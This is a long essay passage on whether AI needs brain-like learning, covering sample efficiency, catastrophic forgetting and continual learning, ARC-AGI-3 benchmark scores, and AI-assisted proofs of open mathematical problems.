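A learner can also get more out of its experience by building a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after each action, and practising in it instead of in the real world. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2025, learned a simulator of the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. After practising in the simulator, it became the first system to obtain diamonds, a long and difficult task, without playing the real game during training. Earlier systems had used about 100 times as much data and performed much worse. The simulator learned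 most of what the players' actions do even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours came with keyboard and mouse records.

EfficientZero V2 (2024) uses a learned model to plan its moves and revisits old experience as the model improves. After the equivalent of about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human reference score on 15 of them. It failed badly on some others. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time, it scored about 100, compared with about 70,000 for a person.

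These systems show that existing kinds of algorithm can be far more sample-efficient than language models in a small world. Imagined practice may not explain how people learn from so little data, though. A program can simulate thousands of years of practice in a few weeks, but a person who replays a chess game in their head could have played a new one in that time. Unless the brain runs a great deal of fast, unconscious simulation, people learn with little practice, real or imagined.

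Language models can use extra computation to make up for limited data in simpler ways. Training on the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as training for as long on new text. Yang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of similar documents in a training set, trained a model to write one from the other, and added the model's output to the training data. Models with three and six billion parameters got up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have brought.

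Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained their model on patterns that simple rules generate on a grid, with no language in them. To predict the next part of a pattern, the model has to infer the rule. About 160 million tokens of these patterns prepared the model for language better than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text did. Later training was 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than training from a random start.

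If unlimited parameters, repeated text and rewritten documents each gave their full reduction in the data needed, and those reductions multiplied, the total reduction from a compute-optimal start would be 8.5 × 4 × 20 = 680 times, far short of 50,000. From a heavily overtrained start, it would be 200 × 4 × 20 = 16,000 times, which is within about a factor of three of 50,000. Both assumptions are optimistic. Familiar methods might therefore close much of the gap or only a small part of it, and nobody has run the experiment at a scale that would settle this.

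### Learning to drive

Driving is the most popular example of the gap outside language. A teenager learns to drive in 20 to 30 hours, which is at most 900 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles while supervising its software. Patel argues that the machines have needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as a teenager, even if the teenager's 16 years of everyday experience count as practice.

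Byrnes's thought experiment makes the comparison fairer by giving the machine a childhood's worth of data too. He expects every known algorithm to fail this test.

Waymo and Tesla already use world models, so the lack of one can't be the whole explanation. Waymo trains its driving software on billions of miles in a learned simulator, and Tesla does something similar with video from its customers' cars.

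A better objection to Byrnes is that the software has to run on a computer in the car. One of Tesla's onboard computers has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses as that. If driving follows a scaling law like Chinchilla's, the number of parameters sets a minimum error that more miles of driving data can't reduce, and a small model needs a huge amount of data to get near that minimum.

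This limit may explain a lot about cars, but it does not apply in a data centre. A company could train a very large driving model there, connect it to a simulator and see whether 30 hours of practice were enough. Success would refute Byrnes even if the model were too big for any car. Work on robots also suggests that more than memory is missing. Patel says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not taught robots to do complex, open-ended tasks on their own.

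### Where recent progress has come from

AI companies have made useful systems even though their models learn inefficiently from data. Each person has to learn separately, but a company can train one model and use it in billions of conversations, so the training can be worthwhile even if it takes far more data than a person needs. However, the supply of human-written text is limited. If companies run short of it and can't produce good substitutes, inefficient learning could stop progress rather than just make it expensive.

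Patel and Han tested how much of the progress in pretraining came from better data and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of training text and a public recipe for building and training a model. They trained models using different pairings of text and recipe, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

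These training runs were small, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and the result may not hold for leading models. Careful filtering helps a small model more than a large one, because a small model has little capacity to spare for bad text. Many improvements to models were also meant to make enormous training runs possible, and tests on small runs can't measure that benefit.

Even so, the study suggests that learning algorithms have become more sample-efficient only slowly. Cleaner text lets a model learn more from each token without any change to the learning algorithm. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, attributes most of the gains from data to better filtering and to synthetic data (training text that models generate). Only the factor of 3.7 reflects changes to the models and how they learn. If six years of such work also cut the data needed by a factor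 of 3.7, closing a 50,000-fold gap at the same rate would take about 50 years. This extrapolation is crude, since saving computation is not the same as saving data and research may speed up.

More recent figures from OpenAI look much more dramatic. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss while arguing that this loss should be used to compare models and set shared safety standards. The measure, log-perplexity, is the next-token loss averaged over a test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

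overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses per token of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. Between the first and last of these models, the probability that a typical prediction assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% to about 47%.

Most of this improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

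There are some doubts about the measurements. OpenAI tested the models on its own code, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test set was small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons across that change. Newer models train on more code, which could also skew the results. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* partly eases this last concern. He measured the perplexity of 19 models with public parameters and got similar results on code, web pages and a mixture of other text.

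The faster fall in loss does not by itself mean that the models have become more sample-efficient. Under the Chinchilla law, ten times as much computation, split optimally between model size and data, lowers the part of the loss above E by about 30%. The model has about 2.8 times as many parameters and trains on about 3.5 times as much data, but the learning algorithm is exactly as efficient as before.

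OpenAI's chart shows loss against date, so it can't separate these possibilities. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. That would help, but measuring sample efficiency would also require the amount of data. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests an ordinary explanation for the sudden change: OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied the research accumulated in that time all at once and used much more computation. Some of that research may have improved sample efficiency, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

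Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models better. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss is unaffected by the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Lorica (2026) gives the example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimates that, at a fixed perplexity, publicly available models gained 6.9 points a year on a similar index, about half the total rate of progress among the best of those models.

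Those gains don't show better sample efficiency either, because reinforcement learning takes so many attempts at each task. A more direct test would be to give a system a video game unlike any it has seen and time how long it takes to play well. Patel lists this learning speed among possible measures of general progress and considers it one of the main ways people still differ from current AI.

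## Learning after training has ended

When a person learns an unfamiliar game, the synapses in their brain change. Developers usually fix a language model's parameters before releasing it, so the model has to learn a new game without changing them. Developers could keep running backpropagation after release, but a network that learns something new this way tends to lose what it learned earlier. Continual learning, which means learning new things after initial training without losing old ones, is therefore one of the clearest differences between brains and today's leading systems.

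### Why new learning erases old learning

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2. In task B, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the correct output is −1. Both weights start at 0, and training on task A finishes before training on task B begins.

| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Output on A (correct: 2) | Output on B (correct: −1) |
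|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on B | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Task B's second input is 0, so the slope for w₂ is 0 and training changes only w₁. The network ends up as bad at task A as it was at the start. Weights of −1 and 3 would solve both tasks, but gradient descent on B alone does not steer the weights toward them, because the error on B contains no information about A.

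When a neural network learns a new task, it can lose its ability to do an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this in 1989 in a network that had learned to add 1 to other digits, then rapidly lost this ability while learning to add 2. Larger networks have more solutions that suit both the old and new tasks, but each gradient still reflects only the current data. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget even more.

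Forgetting is much less of a problem when the tasks are mixed. If training in the example alternates between A and B, fully correcting the error on each in turn, the error on A at the end of each round is 2, then 1, then 0.5, and the weights approach −1 and 3. Pretraining mixes its data in a similar way, so a model can learn chemistry and French at the same time. Forgetting becomes a problem when the model is later trained on new data without the old data.

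Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks. In each task, it had to tell two kinds of ImageNet photograph apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as that of a network without hidden layers. They largely prevented the decline by regularly resetting a few little-used units to random values, which is a small change to backpropagation.

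### Fast and slow memory in the brain

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by using two memories that learn at different speeds. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores individual experiences, while the cortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common.

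The hippocampus can learn quickly because each experience activates only a small fraction of its cells. If two memories each use a random 1% of the cells, they share on average only 1% of each memory's cells, so storing one barely disturbs the other. If each used half the cells, they would share 50% of each memory's cells. But memories that overlap so little are hard to generalise from. The cortex uses overlapping patterns, which help it generalise but make it vulnerable to forgetting, so it has to learn in small steps from a mixture of old and new experiences.

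McClelland and colleagues illustrated this with an artificial network that had learned facts about birds and fish. When they trained it only on penguins, birds that swim and can't fly, it quickly lost knowledge about the other animals. When they mixed penguins in with the other animals, it learned about penguins more slowly but lost little of its earlier knowledge.

The brain seems to get its mixture partly from replay. As a rat runs along a track, place cells in its hippocampus fire, each at its own location. While the rat rests or sleeps afterwards, the same cells often fire again in the same order, but within a fraction of a second. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues used electrical pulses in rats to interrupt the bursts of activity in which replay occurs. These rats learned a maze more slowly than rats that received the same pulses at other moments. The bursts therefore matter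 for learning, though the experiment doesn't show that replay trains the cortex in the way the theory proposes.

The best-known human evidence comes from Henry Molaison. In 1953, surgeons treating his epilepsy removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could still hold a conversation and remember his childhood, and he scored above average on intelligence tests, but he formed almost no new memories of events. Over several days he got better at tracing a star in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. Losing this fast memory left his reasoning largely intact but severely limited what he could learn, and he needed care for the rest of his life.

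A single experience can also change a hippocampal cell in a way that is hard to explain by ordinary Hebbian learning. Hebbian rules measured in the laboratory typically need two neurons to fire repeatedly within tens of milliseconds of each other. Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues found a different rule in mice running on a treadmill. Strong input to a cell's distant dendrites can set off a plateau potential, a rise in voltage that lasts much longer than a spike. Synapses active within a few seconds before or after the plateau become stronger, and on the next lap the cell fires near the place where the plateau occurred. The researchers could turn a cell into a place cell by injecting current into it when the mouse reached a chosen spot, sometimes with a single plateau.

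This is called behavioural timescale plasticity, because its time window matches the pace of an animal's actions. A mouse running at 25 centimetres a second covers half a metre in two seconds, so one plateau can strengthen inputs that were active well before the mouse reached the place where the plateau occurred. Like the teaching signals found in cortical dendrites, the plateau affects particular cells, but it marks a moment to remember and does not have to specify an error.

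Fast learning alone is easy to reproduce in an artificial network. In the two-weight example, one step of the right size solves task B immediately. It is much harder to make such a large change without damaging what the network has already learned. The hippocampus avoids this damage by storing memories separately, and the cortex learns them later.

### What a released model can remember

A released language model can still learn from its context window, the text it can use at one time. If a user defines a made-up word, the model can use it correctly in the next sentence. The definition changes the network's activity but not its parameters. Developers also let the model write notes for itself and add retrieval, which searches a store of documents and copies relevant passages into the context.

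| Where the information is | What it retains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | knowledge and skills from training | everything that happens after release |
| Context window | the current session in great detail | everything, once the session ends or the window overflows |
| Notes | facts, plans and code that the model wrote down | whatever it left out or could not put into words |
| Retrieval | potentially millions of documents | anything the search fails to find |

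Dwarkesh Patel gave examples of these losses in a 2025 essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. When Patel wrote essays with a language model, its first few paragraphs were bad. It began to make good suggestions after he rewrote them, but it lost that feel for his style by the next session. A coding assistant sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with him, because the session summary left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz thought both problems had ordinary solutions. Patel could give the model edited examples at the start, and the assistant could record its reasons in code comments.

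Larger context windows would help too, but they use a lot of memory. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel writes that Llama 3 70B, an older model with 70 billion parameters, needs 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. A million tokens therefore take about 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's parameters. How serious this limit is depends on the job. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reports an estimate that everything he had published in his newsletter, Interconnects, would come to only 500,000 tokens. But an hour of video takes about a million, so a thousand hours of watching someone work would need about 320 terabytes on a model like Llama 3. Newer designs compress the context or use only parts of it at a time.

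Patel also calculates that Llama 3 stores 35 million times as much per token in its context as it did in training, when 15 trillion tokens had to fit into its parameters at about 0.075 bits each. This ratio exaggerates the difference in information, because the 320 kilobytes stored for each token in context are intermediate results that the model can recompute from the text. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, which gives a ratio of about 230. The context still keeps details that training would compress or discard, which helps with exact recall but less with drawing general lessons from months of work.

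### Methods that keep changing the parameters

The simplest way to keep training a model is an artificial version of replay, in which developers mix old data with the new. A small amount of old data can be enough, although Transformer describes updating a model as retraining it on everything it had already learned plus the new material. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model with 10 billion parameters could be trained further on a new collection of English text with only 5% old text in the mix, if the size of the training steps was also adjusted. It did about as well as a model trained from scratch on both collections. This is good evidence that replay works at a useful scale, but the new data came in one batch of hundreds of billions of tokens, far more than a single user's week at work supplies.

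Another approach is to protect the parameters that old skills depend on. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation in 2017, which adds a penalty to the new task's objective:

error on new task + λ × sum of importance × (new value − old value)²

The importance of a parameter is an estimate of how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. In the two-weight example, both weights are equally important to task A. With λ and both importances set to 1, training on B stops at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, and each task's output is wrong by 1. Setting w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 3 would solve both tasks exactly, but the method misses this solution because it protects each weight separately, while A depends only on their sum. Protecting the sum would let training reach the exact solution, but doing this in general requires storing a number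 for every pair of parameters, or about 10¹⁸ numbers for a model with a billion parameters.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits with rearranged pixels and on a sequence of ten Atari games. It caused much less forgetting than ordinary training, but one network trained on all ten games did not perform as well as ten networks trained on one game each. Developers of language models more often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones. Removing the new parameters restores the original model exactly. According to Transformer, LoRA works for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

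Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, is closer to the brain's arrangement because some parts of the network change quickly in response to new information, while others change slowly and preserve older knowledge. The publication Transformer reports that HOPE, a model built this way, outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks. The tests did not measure whether HOPE could learn new skills in realistic settings. Its versions had 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth of the estimated size of Google's leading model at the time. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that his results were enough to solve continual learning.

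On-policy self-distillation starts from the fact that models already learn well within a session. Patel describes a version that moves this learning into the parameters:

1. A model works with a user for a long session and learns things from the context.
2. A copy without that context, the student, attempts a similar task.
3. The model with the context, the teacher, gives its own probability for each token at every point in the student's attempt.
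4. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Suppose the session revealed that a company sends its reports to Leeds. The teacher might give "Leeds" a probability of 0.9 where the student gives it 0.1, so training raises the student's probability. At most other tokens their probabilities are already similar, so training changes little. The student gets information at every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning may give one score for the whole attempt. This method also doesn't require an automatic check of the final result. But the student can learn only what the teacher worked out, including its mistakes.

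In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT reported tests of a closely related method on models with several billion parameters. A single model learned several skills in sequence and largely kept the earlier ones, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations caused much more forgetting. The tests covered only a few skills, far fewer than years of varied work would require. Patel also suggests a more speculative method called dreaming, in which a model builds simulations of its user's tasks and trains on them between sessions.

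Some products already update their parameters after release. Patel's example is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and learns from which ones they accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns the same thing from all of them. Learning how one office works from a few weeks there is very different, and Patel knew of no product that did so by changing its parameters.

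### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how efficiently a system learns after training. It consists of simple games on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no rules and no stated goal, and has to work out both by trying things. The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the system used)²

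A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The Decoder notes that only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them.

The baseline was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made scores depend too much on luck, since one unlucky early choice could rule out a good score. The baseline is now the median number of actions among people who completed the level, from tests with about 500 members of the public. This is easier to match, but if the median player takes twice as many actions as the second-best, the change can raise a score no more than fourfold. The change can't account for much of the progress since March 2026, when every leading model scored below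 1%.

The table shows more recent scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long sessions.

| Model | Standard setup | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
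| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score reported |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which covers results released on December 4. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

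None of this required the models to change their parameters during a game. GPT-6 Astra kept track of objects and rules in a compact notation it invented as it played. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a much smaller system that runs on a single graphics card without internet access. The system records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

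Memory made a large difference, however. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compared two setups for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and compressing the history raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output to a sixth, according to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The model's parameters were the same in both setups, so some of its apparent inability to learn came from the software around it.

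*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further with models from the same period. Its software has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The software scored about 99% with two Claude models. However, the games were public, and the software reran low-scoring games on a stronger model and kept the better result.

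These results are strong evidence that a system with fixed parameters can learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently. They also count against the efficiency claim if efficiency is measured by the experience needed within a new task, but not if it is measured by energy. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game.

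The games test learning only over a short period. People attempted about nine of them in a 90-minute session. The games also have definite goals and fixed rules, which a model can write down completely. A new employee has months to learn a job whose rules may be vague or may change, and much of what they learn is never written down.

### Does a general learner have to learn on the job?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that language models lack something basic because they learn to imitate what people say, while animals learn from what happens after they act. A model in conversation has no goal in the outside world and never finds out whether what it said was right. In his view, a proper learner would learn from experience all the time and need no special training phase.

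Sutton's description fits pretraining better than it fits current systems as a whole. Reinforcement learning rewards models for success, at least where a computer can check the answer. In ARC-AGI-3, models also act, see what happens and revise their expectations. But his objection to a separate training phase still applies, because what they learn in one game does not change their parameters for the next.

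Patel's concern is more practical. Repeated attempts at the same task can teach a model to write software, but not to win an election or build a business. Nobody can rerun an election to see which speech made the difference. A system has to learn such skills from a small amount of real experience, most of which it can get only after release. Patel also doubts that a model can learn a skill from written notes. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and then giving the next beginner written advice.

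Lambert argued in Interconnects, in reply to Patel's 2025 essay, that continual learning is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Few people have given a model all the documents and messages a colleague would know, so its failures on the job may come from missing information. He expected larger contexts and better retrieval to produce something indistinguishable from continual learning, though by different means from a person's. He predicted better context management in 2026 and rapid adaptation within the context in 2027. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that his forecast was, if anything, too cautious for short, well-defined tasks.

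Mowshowitz answered Patel's saxophone comparison by saying that, with enough work, he could write a program that made a robot play the instrument almost perfectly. This shows that written instructions can capture more skill than the comparison suggests. But somebody has to work out what to put in the program, and for many jobs nobody knows how to do that.

Others expect developers to solve the problem by changing parameters. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks people learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. He thinks models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each update, but that both are differences of degree. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would by the end of 2028. Sholto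 Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer. But this year's clearest gains on unfamiliar tasks have come from models that make better use of their context.

A long trial in a real job could settle much of this disagreement. Two copies of a model and a person new to the job would start on the same day. One copy would have a large context, notes and retrieval, and the other would also update its parameters. Every month, all three would get new tasks, and the two copies would repeat a test of their older skills. Lambert would be right if the first copy kept improving for as long as the person did. The result would favour Patel if the first copy levelled off while the second kept improving, and giving the first a much larger context made no difference.

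Even then, the missing part would not have to come from biology. Self-distillation uses ordinary backpropagation, and Sutton's alternative also uses simple, general learning rules. The case for copying the brain would be stronger if both copies stopped improving while a third, with a separate fast memory modelled on the hippocampus, kept improving.

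## What simplified algorithms have achieved

While researchers debated which parts of the brain to copy, systems with few of those parts solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Few people expected this. In 2022, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers. He thought AI was far from being able to fill in the missing details of his proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted that he had not imagined that AI would find the proofs itself within five years.

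The companies have not published exactly how they trained their newest internal models, but they trained the earlier ones with backpropagation on simple objectives.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that if the proofs held up, his field had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades. He also noted that the AI solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, so it must have tried more than 3,700.

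The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed three weeks later. Two companies' systems found it separately, so it was not a fluke of one system. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted proofs that were easier to follow but gave slower algorithms.

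### How 10,000 agents solved a Millennium Prize problem

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is the most detailed account of such a system at work. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws to moving fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, counteracts this by smoothing the motion.

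OpenAI's system consisted of many agents, which were copies of one model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group. The work went like this:

1. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones.
2. They gave each group a different version of the question. Some groups tried to prove that smooth motion always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down.
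3. Nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this solution.
4. The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others.
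5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The solution is a swirl of fluid that spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as it narrows. Several terms in the equations grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the outside force on the fluid stays smooth. The proof doesn't show whether the same thing can happen without an outside force, though the official prize rules accept either version.

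People chose the problem, divided it up and decided when to change direction. OpenAI says its later prompts drew on the agents' results. But the general approach may already have been circulating among mathematicians. Scientific American reported that the proof followed a method similar to one that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been using. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. It also says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

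In August 2026, Anthropic described an unsuccessful attempt by a research version of Claude, with more human guidance, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the important zeros of a certain function, the inputs at which it equals zero, lie on a single line. If true, it limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude's attempt raised this to 67.2%.

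Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a full proof on November 20. According to his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that this took months of repeated work by an expert, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

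The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, and nobody yet understands all of it, but the evidence that it is correct is very strong. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement. Several checking programs then accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

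### What the proofs refute

A defender of the scope claim has to name the lagging tasks in advance, and for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that after earlier results one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. That is much harder to say about the problem people had most often singled out as a warning sign. Yudkowsky also says that a week before the proof, forecasters still didn't expect one until 2035.

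The results therefore refute any version of the argument that says these systems cannot do research-level reasoning. They also make it hard to call the systems "decoys", as van Rooij and colleagues would, because Lean rejects a text that resembles a proof but contains an invalid step. However, the intractability proof was about human behaviour, not theorems.

The Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to a mathematician whose view Torres reports. A sceptic might object that the systems only recombine what mathematicians have already written, but human proofs also build on earlier work, and everyone else had failed to find the combination that works.

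None of this affects the efficiency claim. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, roughly 600 times as many words as a person hears or reads by age 18. If 10,000 agents worked throughout the 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work. Mathematicians may well have spent longer than that on the problem since 1934 without solving it, so the run may have been efficient by that standard. But the model had first trained on far more text than any mathematician could read.

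### Where the same systems still lag

The best argument for the scope claim is that these abilities are so uneven. In a discussion of objections to his forecasts, Patel said that AI systems are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". His view deserves some weight because he has used the models heavily and has a real job to fill, but it is one employer's impression. To test it, researchers could give several models and several editors the same footage and instructions, and have judges compare the results without knowing who made them.

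The evidence about robots is no better. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind predicted that within a year AI would control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. His forecast suggests that AI can't do this yet, but it doesn't measure how far behind AI is. He also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by then. On ARC-AGI-3, models have already learned simple unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, so the gap in games, at least, is closing.

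In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that proof is only the latest part of mathematics to be opened to machines, after calculation and symbol manipulation. He ranks asking the right questions and inventing new fields, such as probability theory, above proof. A machine can't find good questions by trying them all. With 50 symbols, for example, there are about 10¹³⁶ possible lines of 80 characters. Even if only one in 10⁴⁰ were a meaningful statement, that would leave 10⁹⁶, more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Mathematicians find important questions while considering only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

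Ord also tries to measure how much of the work of finding a theorem is done by posing the question. If a theorem takes 500 bits to write down, the question of whether it is true already contains 499 of them, and the answer adds only one. Counting bits seems a poor guide to difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis fits in a sentence and was posed in 1859, but establishing the answer took 17 million lines of code.

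He published the essay in August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes result. He wrote that there was "very little evidence either way" about whether AI can ask good questions, because nobody has a good benchmark for it. The later proofs offer a little evidence that it can, since a long proof needs useful intermediate questions and the agents must have found many of them. But the agents had a known goal they could use to judge which questions were useful, and someone who founds a new field doesn't.

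In response to Ord's point, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) notes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. This shows that the ability isn't necessary for all hard proofs, but not that AI has it. Mathematicians disagree about what AI will be able to do next. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto assumes in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all of mathematics. Fortnow still thinks that settling whether P equals NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, although he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

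Even if all these gaps are real, they don't clearly point to missing biology. The systems do best where a computer can check the answer, and video editing has no automatic check because good editing is partly a matter of taste. Ord suggests that AI may lack the skill of asking questions because developers have no good data or reward to teach it with. That would be a problem with the training objective, as Marblestone suspects, and not with the artificial neuron or the learning rule.

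### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives the best-known general argument against building more into learning systems. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton repeatedly saw researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and a more general method that could use more computation overtook the program.

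In 1997, a chess program that relied on deep search defeated the world champion. Many researchers had instead been trying to build programs that captured how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced methods that used features designed by people. Sutton concluded that researchers should focus on search and learning, because both keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

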